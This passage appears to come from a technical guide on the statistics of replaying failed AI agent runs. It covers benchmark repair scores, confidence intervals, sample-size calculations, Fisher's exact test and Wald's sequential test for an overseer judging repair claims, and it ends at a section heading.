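xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score of the 13 models tested, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). The score is the difference between the agents' success rate after the model's replacement actions (55.8% of continuations) and after their own actions at the same steps (4.5%). The lowest score was +32.3 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is only weak evidence that one model is better than another.

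Subtracting the control's success rate lowered Grok 4.7's score by only 4.5 points, but it lowered some other models' scores by more than twice as much. The agents succeeded in 47.7% of continuations after repairs by Claude Fable 5.1 and in 45.5% after repairs by Claude Opus 5.5, but after the subtraction Opus 5.5 leads by 42.9 to 36.1. The models had chosen different steps, and an agent's chance of recovering by itself varies along a run. When the chosen step was in the first quarter of a run, replaying the agent's own action led to success 19% of the time, compared with 5%, 2% and 9% in the second, third and fourth quarters. At the final step the rate is always zero, because repeating the last action reproduces the recorded end state.

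A baseline without any diagnosis shows how misleading uncorrected success rates can be. It picks a step at random and replays the agent's own action there. The agents succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations without any repair. Subtracting the control gives a score of −0.6 points, with an interval from −2 to 0.

The −0.6 is weaker evidence than it seems, and the 27.7% is the useful number. Both sides of the subtraction replay the same action at the same step, so the difference has to be near zero. It amounts to two continuations out of 310. Two independent sets of continuations with similar success rates would normally give an interval several points wider, so the two sides probably shared most of their continuations, which the benchmark's software stores for reuse.

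### Why recovery was common at random steps and rare at the first checkpoint

Replays of the same 62 runs succeeded 27.7% of the time from random steps but 3.5% of the time from the runs' first checkpoints, a difference Canale and Soulis do not explain.

Luck in the selection explains very little of the low success rate. A run stayed in the benchmark only if its five test replays went badly, so some of the runs must have been unlucky and would do better in a second test. But 3.5% of 310 continuations is 11 successes, so 51 of the 62 runs had none and 11 had one. If all the runs had the same success probability, about 4% would fit this pattern.

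The step's position is a better explanation. The selection rule tests only the step just before the agent's first irreversible action. By then the agent may have read the wrong policy or overlooked an order. A replay from an earlier step gives it another chance to find the right information. Replays from later steps should succeed even less often than replays from the checkpoint. The chance of success can rise and fall during a run, but in runs that end in failure it falls on average.

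Nearly all the recoveries would then have to come from steps before the first checkpoint. If these make up half of all steps, the agents would have to succeed from them 52% of the time to reach 27.7% overall. If they make up a third, the agents would have to succeed 76% of the time, which is hard to believe for tasks they had failed at least twice in three attempts. Position probably explains part of the gap, and perhaps most of it, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine how much.

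The overseer therefore has to start the control from the same step as the alternative. An overseer who measured the control at the first checkpoint but tested replacements at random steps would credit a replacement that changes nothing with 24 points.

ReplayRCA also tests models as supervisors that watch a run while it happens. A supervisor may replace one irreversible action and doesn't know whether the run will fail. Canale and Soulis mixed 25 control runs that were likely to succeed with the 62 failures, to check for harm from unnecessary interventions. They found almost no harm, even though one supervisor intervened in 8 of the 25 controls. On the failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 after seeing the completed run and +30.6 when it watched live.

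### The same failure, another failure or a repair

Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems, which produced 536 failed runs. Human annotators marked the step where each failure began and described its type. The researchers used this dataset, SymFail, to test whether a replay reproduces the same failure.

When the systems started again from the beginning, the same failure appeared in 67.97% of attempts, compared with 80.78% when SymTrace restored the history up to the marked step. All three attempts reproduced the failure in 52.43% of cases with restoration, up from 41.42% without it. In the 71% of cases that reused only two or three recorded steps, the gain over a full rerun was 9.80 percentage points. With nine or more reused steps, it was 25.69 points. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. In an audit of 72 of its judgements, all five confirmed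 errors were reproductions it had missed, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

A replay that doesn't reproduce the original failure usually fails in some other way. Nearly a third of the full reruns did not show the original failure, yet rerunning each task up to three times solved only 6.90% of the tasks. An overseer estimating p_A should therefore count a control as a failure even if it fails differently from the original. But if the controls fail for many different reasons, fixing the one fault the critic noticed may not help much.

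The 6.90% was the best result among methods that restart the whole task. Asking the system to reflect on its earlier answer solved 4.29%, and adding critic-style feedback solved 3.73%. Luan and colleagues then tried a targeted intervention, in which fixed rules and a judging model look for a suspicious step, SymTrace restores the history before it, and the agent receives an instruction describing the symptom. This repaired 20.15% of the failures with a single attempt, while the other methods had up to three.

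The study didn't replay the same suspicious steps without an instruction, so some of the 20.15% may be spontaneous recovery. The closest comparison is an intervention at a random step, which repaired 3.73%. This isn't a pure control, because the agent still received a general instruction to check its work, but the low rate suggests that these agents rarely recovered by themselves, unlike those in OpsWorld. Recovery rates in one environment are a poor guide to those in another, so the overseer has to measure them in each one.

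A run can also pass on a lucky guess. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system never found the data. In a rerun, it answered 30% from general knowledge of the weather and said so, and the checker accepted the answer.

### What is lost by testing only stable tasks

One way to get reliable replays is to exclude tasks that behave unreliably. Before training, Li and colleagues ran each candidate task's reference solution three times in separate sandboxes, changing the random seed and the order of the tests each time. They kept a task only if all three runs gave identical test results. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, two collections of software-repair tasks, and left 3,472 tasks. In SWE-Gym, results usually differed because tests depended on the order of items in a set, randomised hashing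 or time zones.

Three runs catch only the most unreliable tests. A test that fails at random 10% of the time has a 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% chance of giving the same result all three times and passing the filter. The filter also runs only the reference solution, and an agent's own code may be unreliable in ways that the reference is not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some randomness remains after filtering.

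Losing 7% to 9% of the tasks hardly matters for training, but it matters more to an overseer because the excluded tasks are not a random sample. Faults that depend on timing, network conditions or the order of events are the most likely to fail a stability test, and they are common in service repair. If the broken server only fails under heavy traffic, a filter would remove the case that the overseer has to judge. The overseer should then record that replay could not test the claim.

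Selecting stable failures also makes repairs look more effective. Suppose a replacement action raises the agent's success probability to 90%. The gain is 86 percentage points on a run that had a 4% chance of recovering anyway, but only 30 on a run that had a 60% chance. ReplayRCA kept 62 of the 124 clean failures and excluded those the agent could often avoid or recover from. The 51.3-point gain therefore applies to stable failures, and the average over all failed runs would probably be lower.

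### Checks before any verdict

Two further controls test the procedure itself. A positive control replays an action known to work, such as the repair the engineers eventually made, and a negative control does nothing. Canale and Soulis ran a similar test on 720 generated tasks. A program with access to the correct results passed every task, and an agent that took no action failed every one. In the earlier example with the expired login token, a positive control using the same token would have revealed the problem.

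Hosted models and outside services change over time, so the overseer should alternate between replaying the restart and the rollback instead of finishing one before starting the other. If a check fails, the overseer should fix the cause and repeat the replays of both actions, because deleting only the results that look odd would bias the comparison.

| Check | Symptom if it fails |
|---|---|
| Files, processes and message history match the record | A command in a throwaway branch, or a re-executed step, gives a different answer from the log |
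| The original action has its recorded immediate effect | The restart produces a new error message, or the service is healthy before the agent has done anything |
| Outside data that the history mentions still exist | The agent looks up something it created earlier and finds nothing |
| Clocks and login tokens are valid for both actions | Requests fail with expiry errors, or several scheduled jobs start right after the restore |
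| Each branch has its own random numbers | Identifiers or temporary file names repeat across replays, or every outcome is the same |
| Step counters and limits match the original run | Continuations run past the 18 remaining steps or stop before them |
| A known repair succeeds and doing nothing fails | Replays succeed or fail whatever the action |
| The checker is consistent | Two checks of the same final state disagree |
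| Control replays start at the same step and alternate with those of the alternative | The restart's success rate changes with the time of day or the batch |

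## How many replays a claim needs

Once the restored state has passed these checks, the overseer can start counting successes. The number of replays needed depends on how large a difference in success rate matters and how often the overseer is willing to be wrong. The usual formulas for this number assume that the replays are independent.

### The range around a success rate

Score a replay 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With success probability p, the score averages p, and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is

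p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent scores add, so the number of successes in n replays has variance np(1 − p). The success rate is the number of successes divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error given earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest at p = 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many replays.

With many replays, the observed rate p̂ approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and lies within 1.96 standard errors of p 95% of the time. This gives the textbook 95% confidence interval,

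p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Over many experiments, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals should contain the true success rate. When each experiment has only a few replays, the share is much lower. Suppose the rollback's true success probability is 0.8 and the overseer runs five replays. All five succeed in about a third of such experiments, and the interval then shrinks to the single value 1, which excludes 0.8. Across all possible results, from zero to five successes, the interval contains 0.8 only 67% of the time.

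A hundred trials are still not quite enough for the normal approximation to give accurate 95% intervals. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions per evaluation, the 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation, contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

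The Wilson interval corrects most of the error by calculating the standard error from the unknown p instead of the estimate. It contains every p that satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives its two ends:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. If k of n replays succeed, the interval's lower end is the p at which k or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the p at which k or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time. In the example with p = 0.8 and five replays, the Wilson interval contains the true value 94% of the time and the exact interval 99%.

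| Replays | Successes | Normal 95% interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% | 28% to 99% |
| 16 | 13 | 62% to 100.4% | 57% to 93% | 54% to 96% |
| 100 | 80 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |
| 385 | 308 | 76% to 84% | 76% to 84% | 76% to 84% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. But an overseer who has promised a maximum error rate has a reason to accept the extra width. The exact interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is, while the Wilson interval falls below 95% for some values of p.

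*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this limit as only loosely informed by simulations, and an exact interval from five replays is still valid, though very wide.

### When every replay ends the same way

Five successes in five replays give a 95% lower bound of about 0.55 on the rollback's success probability. This bound is the lowest probability p that would still produce five out of five 5% of the time, so p⁵ = 0.05 and p = 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. It is one-sided, meaning the whole 5% allowance for error is on one side. The result narrowly rules out the doubter's figure of 0.5, but the rollback could still fail four times in ten.

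A longer unbroken run of successes can support a claim of a higher success probability. Showing at the 5% significance level that the probability is above 0.8 takes 14 successes in a row, because an action that succeeds 80% of the time would produce such a run with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Showing that it is above 0.95 takes 59.

If all n replays fail, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the success probability satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failures in 100 replays, for example, the upper bound is about 3%. The approximation is good for more than about 30 replays but poor for five, where it gives 60% instead of the exact 45%.

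An overseer who sees the restart fail in all five control replays may conclude that it never works, when its true success probability could be over 40%. The selection rule in ReplayRCA allowed one success in five control replays. For a single run with that result, the one-sided upper bound on the success probability is 66%. The rule worked for the selected runs as a group, but it didn't establish that any particular run was a stable failure.

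### Adding what the overseer already knows

A Bayesian overseer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the results. Using a beta distribution as the prior makes the update easy to calculate. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). Observing k successes in n replays multiplies the density by p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), so the updated distribution, the posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

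Bowyer and colleagues use Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of p as equally likely. After five successes out of five, the posterior is Beta(6, 1). Its mean is 86%, and the probability that p is at least 0.8 is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. (The calculation with odds in the critic's example was the special case in which p could only be 0.8 or 0.5.)

Suppose instead that the overseer has often seen similar repairs, that they worked about 40% of the time, and that this experience deserves as much weight as ten replays. The prior is then Beta(4, 6), and the same five successes give a posterior mean of only 60%. With 80 successes in 100 replays, the posterior mean is 79% under the earlier prior and 76% under this one. The verdict from five replays can therefore depend on the prior, so the overseer should write the prior down before seeing the results.

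### A threshold test for the rollback

In the broken-service example, the critic says the rollback succeeds 80% of the time and the doubter says 50%. Suppose the overseer will accept a 5% chance of a false confirmation if the doubter is right and wants 80% power if the critic is right.

In the normal approximation, the cutoff for confirming has to lie 1.645 standard errors above 0.5, because only 5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. It also has to lie 0.842 standard errors below 0.8, so that 80% of the results are above it. Setting the two expressions for the cutoff equal gives

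0.5 + 1.645√(0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.8 − 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2/n).

The solution is √n = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.4)/0.3 = 3.86, so n is 14.9, or 15 replays after rounding up.

Fifteen replays are too few because successes come in whole numbers, and neither 11 nor 12 works well as the threshold. Requiring 11 successes would confirm a wrong claim 5.9% of the time. Requiring 12 keeps false confirmations low but loses much of the test's power to confirm a correct claim. These probabilities come from the binomial distribution.

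| Replays | Successes required | False confirmation if p = 0.5 | Power if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 1.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 12 | 3.8% | 79.8% |
| 17 | 13 | 2.5% | 75.8% |
| 18 | 13 | 4.8% | 86.7% |

Sixteen replays miss the target by a fifth of a percentage point, and seventeen miss it by more because the overseer must then require another success. The smallest design that meets both conditions is 18 replays, with confirmation at 13 or more successes. The overseer has to choose these numbers in advance, because checking after every replay and stopping when the results look favourable would raise the false confirmation rate. Stopping early requires a separate rule.

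The test can distinguish a success probability of 0.8 from one of 0.5, but it can't show that the rollback's success probability, p, is at least 0.8. A result of 13 out of 18 is only 72%, below the critic's claim. With a uniform prior, that result gives a 97% probability that p is above 0.5 but only a 16% probability that it is 0.8 or more. A rollback that works 65% of the time, which fits neither party's description, would pass about 36% of such tests.

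A company that wants to rely on the rollback may need the stricter result. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a tool that tests whether an agent has become worse after a change, and its rule for thresholds also fits replays. The verdict is a pass if the whole Wilson interval is at or above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the threshold is 85%. The result is inconclusive with 50 or 100 runs and a pass with 200.

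Suppose the claim is that the rollback had at least a 0.8 probability of success, and the true probability is 0.9. If the test limits false confirmations to 5%, the normal approximation gives about 83 replays for an 80% chance of confirming the claim. If the true probability is exactly 0.8, the claim is still true, but the test will confirm it only about 5% of the time, however many replays the overseer runs. This is because a test that rarely confirms the claim when the probability is just below 0.8 will also rarely confirm it at 0.8.

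The number of replays therefore depends on the success probability at which the critic's claim counts as wrong, a threshold the claim doesn't include. If the threshold is 0.5, 18 replays are enough. The closer it is to 0.8, the more replays the test needs.

### A contrast test costs more

For a contrast claim, the overseer has to estimate the restart's success probability as well. The variance of the difference between the two observed rates is the sum of their variances. The same reasoning as before gives the number of replays for each action, or "arm":

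n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)².

For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. Bhardwaj's tool tests only for deterioration, so it uses a one-sided z₁ of 1.645. An overseer who also wants to detect whether the rollback makes things worse should use a two-sided test, which allows a 2.5% error rate in each direction and raises z₁ to 1.96.

| True success rates | Replays per arm, two-sided | Both arms together | Per arm, one-sided |
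|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 91 | 182 | 72 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 770 | 303 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 3,124 | 1,231 |

Halving the difference between the success rates roughly quadruples the number of replays needed. The standard error must also halve to keep the difference the same number of standard errors from zero, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of replays. The second row requires 4.2 times as many replays as the first because outcomes also vary slightly more when success rates are near 50% than when they are near 30%.

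Testing a contrast takes more replays than testing a threshold. Suppose the rollback succeeds 80% of the time and the restart 50%, again with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. If the overseer knew the restart's rate to be exactly 50%, the rollback would need the same 15 replays as before, by the normal approximation. If the overseer has to measure the restart's rate, the uncertainty in that measurement raises the rollback's replays to 29, and the restart needs another 29, for a total of 58.

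These figures are for showing that there is some difference. Confirming the margin in a contrast claim takes more replays. If the true rates are 80% and 40%, about 20 replays per arm will probably show that the rollback is better. Showing that it is better by more than 20 points takes about 79 per arm, because the true difference is only 20 points above that margin.

Bhardwaj requires both a statistically significant difference and an observed difference of at least the margin, δ. When the true difference is exactly δ, the observed difference falls below δ about half the time, so this rule misses about half of these cases no matter how many runs there are. The power at this difference therefore can't be 1 − β, such as 90%, as the accompanying theorem states.

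### Five replays of a refund task

One task in Canale and Soulis's ReplayRCA shows how little five replays per arm can establish. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. After 44 steps, the checker rejected the result because the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models' diagnoses differed more on this task than on any other in the benchmark.

Fisher's exact test is the right way to compare so few replays. If the repair made no difference, the successes would fall at random among the ten replays. The p-value is the chance that they would then split between repair and control at least as unevenly as observed. Suppose the repair succeeds in five replays out of five and the control in one out of five. There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten replays succeed, and 5 of them include all five repair replays. That is a chance of 2.4%, and adding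 the equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of 4.8%.

| Replacement | Models that proposed it | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New e-mail at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 |
| New e-mail at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.21 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 |
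| Different refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.17 |

Canale and Soulis score the second and third rows at +60 points each and the last at −60. None of these three results is distinguishable from chance by the usual 5% standard. With five replays per arm, the observed difference must be at least 80 points to reach significance. Even if the true success probabilities were 80% and 20%, the test would detect the difference only 38% of the time.

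The first row barely passes, and its result depends on a single control replay. If the original e-mail had succeeded in two of its five replays instead of one, p would have been 0.17. Seven models with the same result are also not seven independent confirmations, because the benchmark runs only one set of five control replays for each step and compares all seven proposals with it.

An overseer could draw a stronger conclusion from these data by treating the new e-mails as one action. Nine models proposed a new e-mail, and 43 of the 45 continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the original. This difference gives a p-value of about 0.0003 if the 45 continuations were run separately. But the e-mails were worded differently, so the overseer would need to have decided to combine them before seeing the results.

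The Bayesian calculation looks more favourable to the repairs. Bhardwaj suggests giving each arm its own beta distribution and calculating the probability that one rate exceeds the other by at least δ. With uniform priors and δ set to 20 percentage points, that probability is 95% for the first row, 84% for the second and 85% for the third. These results are consistent with the p-values, but they depend on a prior under which large differences between two actions are common. An overseer who thinks most replacements change little should start from a more sceptical prior.

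The agent succeeded in three of five control replays from step 42 and one of five from step 43. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). A real difference is also plausible, because a control at step 42 repeats a refund and then lets the agent write a new e-mail, while a control at step 43 repeats the faulty e-mail.

### Why five replays can be enough for an average

Five replays per arm can still be informative when averaged over a benchmark. For one task, the standard error of the difference between two arms of five can be as large as √(0.25/5 + 0.25/5), or 32 points. If errors are independent across tasks, they mostly cancel out, and the standard error of the average difference over 62 tasks is at most 32/√62, or about 4 points.

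Canale and Soulis checked this by recalculating the scores from fewer continuations. Using three of the five changed a model's score by 1.4 points on average, and the resulting ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all five. With a single continuation, the average change was only 3.2 points, but the correlation fell to 0.79.

More continuations would therefore do little to tell the models apart. The main obstacle is that the models' relative performance varies from task to task. The difference between two of the top six models had a standard deviation of 33 points across tasks. Canale and Soulis estimate that detecting an average difference of 10 points would take about 84 tasks, and detecting 5 points would take about 337, again four times as many.

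The claim about the broken service concerns one action at one step. The overseer has no other tasks to average over, so they can reduce the uncertainty only by replaying that step more times.

### Do two sets of replays agree?

Another way to check whether there are enough replays is to repeat the whole measurement. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Zhang chose four steps from each of 43 recorded runs, 172 in total. At each step, Zhang replayed the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated all the replays with new random seeds. The two sets, called banks A and B, contain 27,520 continuations combined.

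For each step, Zhang estimated the success rate of the original action minus the average success rate of the four alternatives. Zhang then compared estimates from the first 1, 3, 8 or 16 replays per action in bank A with estimates from all 16 in bank B. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of estimates. Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for none.

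| Replays per action in bank A | Pearson | Spearman | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 13.6 points |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 9.2 points |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 7.1 points |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 5.6 points |

More replays made the numbers agree much better but hardly improved the rankings. This can happen, for example, if one of five steps has a large effect and the other four have almost none.

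| Step | Effect in bank A | Effect in bank B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +60 | +55 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +5 | −5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | +2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | −5 | +5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | +2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.96 because the one large effect dominates it and appears in both banks. The Spearman correlation is zero because it weights every rank equally, and chance determines the order of the four small effects. Sixteen replays are enough to find a step that matters a lot, but not to tell which of two nearly irrelevant steps matters more.

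Ties have a similar effect. If the agent fails in every replay of all five actions, the estimated effect is exactly zero, and many steps in Zhang's data share that value. Of the 258 pairs of steps to rank within the 43 runs, 108 were tied in at least one bank. The banks gave the same order for 103 of the other 150 pairs, or 69%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Leaving out runs whose estimates are all tied can make a ranking look better than it is. The median Spearman correlation within a run was 0.60, almost twice the correlation over all steps together, but it could be calculated for only 29 of the 43 runs. The other 14 had the same estimate at all four steps in at least one bank. The correlation over all steps is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.52. There is stronger evidence that the two kinds of correlation differ, with a difference of 0.41 and an interval from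 0.20 to 0.60.

With the 16 replays per action in bank B, Zhang could distinguish the effect from zero at only 3 of the 172 individual steps, partly because the method is very cautious. It calculates an exact 99% interval for each of the five actions and then combines the least favourable ends. If all the alternatives failed every time, the original action would need at least 10 successes in 16 replays to count as different. A Fisher test against the 64 pooled failures would reach p = 0.04 with only two successes. But that test is too lenient for 172 steps at once, because a 5% error rate would produce eight or nine false alarms even if no action made any difference.

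The other reason is that most of these steps probably had small effects. The median width of the combined intervals was 59 points, close to the 56-point minimum the method can produce with 16 replays. It reaches that minimum only when every action either always fails or always succeeds, so at a typical step, nearly all the replays of each action ended the same way.

An estimate of zero still doesn't prove that a step has no effect. In an earlier measurement with three replays per action, 105 of the steps had an estimated effect of zero. With 16 replays, 31 of those estimates were no longer zero, though none was clearly different from zero. An average over four alternatives also provides little information about the best one.

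Zhang separately tested the choice of a replacement action on 30 failed runs. At the step where the agent had been least confident of its action, Zhang chose the alternative with the most successes in bank A as the repair. Zhang then used bank B to measure how well the repair worked, so that a lucky count in bank A could not inflate the result. The repairs raised the success rate by 8.5 points over replays of the original action, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6. The gain was 8.3 points when Zhang chose the repair using eight replays per alternative instead of 16, and 4.4 points when using one or three. The intervals are too wide to show that these differences are real.

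## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

The 18-replay test of the rollback sometimes runs longer than necessary. It confirms the critic's claim if at least 13 replays succeed, so the verdict is settled at the thirteenth success or the sixth failure. The overseer can stop at either point without changing the error rates. But this saves only a few replays, and an overseer who has just seen six successes in a row will want to stop much sooner.

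### Checking an ordinary test after every replay

One shortcut is to run an ordinary significance test after each replay and confirm the claim at the first p-value below 5%. Suppose the doubter is right, so the rollback's success probability is 0.5, and the overseer gives up after 18 replays. With the exact one-sided binomial test, the first significant result can occur at only six of the 18 replays.

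| First significant result | False confirmations up to this point |
|---|---|
| 5 successes in 5 replays | 3.1% |
| 7 in 8 | 5.1% |
| 9 in 11 | 6.3% |
| 10 in 13 | 7.9% |
| 12 in 16 | 8.8% |
| 13 in 18 | 9.9% |

Each check alone has at most a 5% chance of a false confirmation, but one lucky result at any check is enough to produce one, so the total chance is about twice the stated rate. Without a limit on the number of replays, it would rise slowly towards 100%. As *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) explains, the guarantee of an ordinary p-value holds when the sample size is fixed in advance, not when it depends on the data.

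Comparisons of two success rates have the same problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated up to 500 trials of each of two robot control policies. When the policies were equally good, running Barnard's test (an exact test for two success rates) after every trial raised the false positive rate above the intended 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

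In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in factories. It multiplies together the factors from the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, 1.6 for each success and 0.4 for each failure. After s successes and f failures, their product, called the likelihood ratio, is

L = 1.6^s × 0.4^f.

The overseer continues until L reaches an upper bound U, which confirms the claim, or a lower bound D, which rejects it.

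The bounds follow from the two error rates. Let α be the chance of a false confirmation and β the chance of a missed one. Any sequence of results that ends at the upper bound is at least U times as likely under the critic's figure as under the doubter's. Adding up all these sequences gives 1 − β ≥ Uα. The same argument at the lower bound gives β ≤ D(1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities, which ignores the overshoot, the amount by which the last replay carries L past a bound. With α = 5% and β = 20%,

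U = (1 − β)/α = 0.8/0.05 = 16 and D = β/(1 − α) = 0.2/0.95 = 0.21.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each success adds 0.470 to a running total and each failure subtracts 0.916. The overseer confirms the claim if the total reaches 2.77 and rejects it if the total falls to −1.56. Six straight successes are enough to confirm the claim (2.82), and two straight failures to reject it (−1.83).

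A failure counts almost exactly twice as much as a success here, so the overseer can avoid logarithms by adding 1 point for each success and subtracting 2 for each failure. The overseer confirms at +6 and rejects at −4. This gives the same verdicts as the full calculation for the first 37 replays.

Wald also showed that the average number of replays, multiplied by the average change per replay, equals the average final total. If the critic is right, the total rises by an average of 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 per replay. It ends at the upper bound 80% of the time and at the lower bound 20% of the time, for an average of 1.91, so the test takes about 1.91/0.193, or 10 replays, on average. If the doubter is right, the total falls by an average of 0.223 per replay and ends at an average of −1.34, so the test takes about 6 replays.

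The true averages are slightly higher because of the overshoot. Counting every possible sequence of results gives the exact values.

| True success probability | Claim confirmed | Average replays | Undecided after 18 | Undecided after 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 7.6 | 7% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 13.3 | 21% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 11.4 | 12% | 2% |

The fixed test has nearly the same error rates (4.8% false confirmations and 87% power) but usually needs all or most of its 18 replays.

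Wald's test still assumes that replays are independent and that the success probability stays constant. If all branches drew the same random numbers, half of the wrong claims in this example would pass after six identical successes. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which applies sequential tests to model evaluation, notes that stopping points vary between runs, which can make results harder to reproduce. One overseer might need twenty replays to test a claim, while another might stop after six for the same claim.

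### When the truth lies between the two values

The test takes longest when the rollback's success probability is around 0.7, because successes and failures then nearly cancel and the total drifts only slowly towards a bound. The two verdicts are about equally likely in this case, and neither error rate applies because neither party's figure is correct.

In this example, the average stays below 18 replays even in the worst case. With stricter error rates, a sequential test can need more replays on average than a fixed test. If the overseer wanted both error rates at 0.1%, a fixed test would need about 86 replays by the normal approximation. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test would average 111 if the success probability were about 0.66, which is midway between the hypotheses on the test's scale.

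A cap on the number of replays prevents very long tests. If the overseer stops after 30 replays and calls an undecided test inconclusive, false confirmations cannot increase, and the power falls only from 86% to 84%. With a cap of 18, it falls to 75%, well below the fixed test's power. An overseer who is limited to 18 replays and cares most about detecting a correct claim should therefore use the fixed test.

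Engineers faced the same choice in statistical model checking, which uses random simulations to test whether a system meets a requirement often enough. *UPPAAL-SMC* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool for systems in which timing matters, such as trains sharing a single-track bridge. For many of these systems, no algorithm can calculate the exact probability of meeting the requirement. The tool simulates the system, scores each run as a success or a failure, and applies Wald's test.

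Their users usually start with one threshold θ instead of two rival figures, so Bulychev and colleagues place one hypothesis a little above θ and the other a little below it. If the true success rate lies in the gap between them, called the indifference region, the user accepts either verdict. An overseer can test a threshold claim of 0.8 the same way, for example with 0.75 against 0.85. With the earlier error rates, Wald's approximation gives an average of 40 replays if the true success rate is 0.75, 68 if it is about 0.80 and 64 if it is 0.85. A fixed test would need about 103. Narrowing the region makes the verdict more precise but increases all these numbers.

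### Checking the savings reported for AgentAssay

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's tool for detecting deterioration, also offers Wald's test. In his example, a healthy agent succeeds 90% of the time and a worse one 80%. The test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the deterioration. He gives an average of 52 trials for the healthy agent and 34 for the worse one, but Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases.

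In this version of the test, each success subtracts 0.118 from the total and each failure adds 0.693, and testing stops when the total reaches −2.25 or 2.89. On average, the healthy agent's total falls by 0.0367 per trial and ends at −1.99, so the test takes 54.4 trials. The worse agent's total rises by an average of 0.0444 per trial and ends at 2.38, so the test takes 53.5 trials. The claimed 69% saving for a worse agent is therefore too high.

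The fixed test used for comparison also has the wrong number of trials. Bhardwaj reports 109, but his formula gives 190 because it is a two-sided formula for comparing two measured rates. Here Wald's test replaces a one-sided test of a single rate, which needs about 102 trials, so the real saving is about half.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test always stopped after 22 trials, compared with 100 for the fixed test. He reports this as 78% fewer trials at the same error rates. But the agents passed every trial, and the test reaches a favourable verdict fastest when there are no failures. The experiments didn't include an agent whose success rate had fallen, so they couldn't measure how often the test misses one.

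Bhardwaj also proposes a "warm start", in which the total begins at a value based on earlier trials. He acknowledges that this can increase the error rate if the earlier trials came from a different version of the agent, but considers the effect small for up to 20 trials. In his example, 20 earlier passes would start the total at −2.36, already beyond the bound for passing, so the changed agent would pass without running once. An overseer who has changed the wording of the rollback command since the earlier replays should start the total from zero.

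### Stopping at any time

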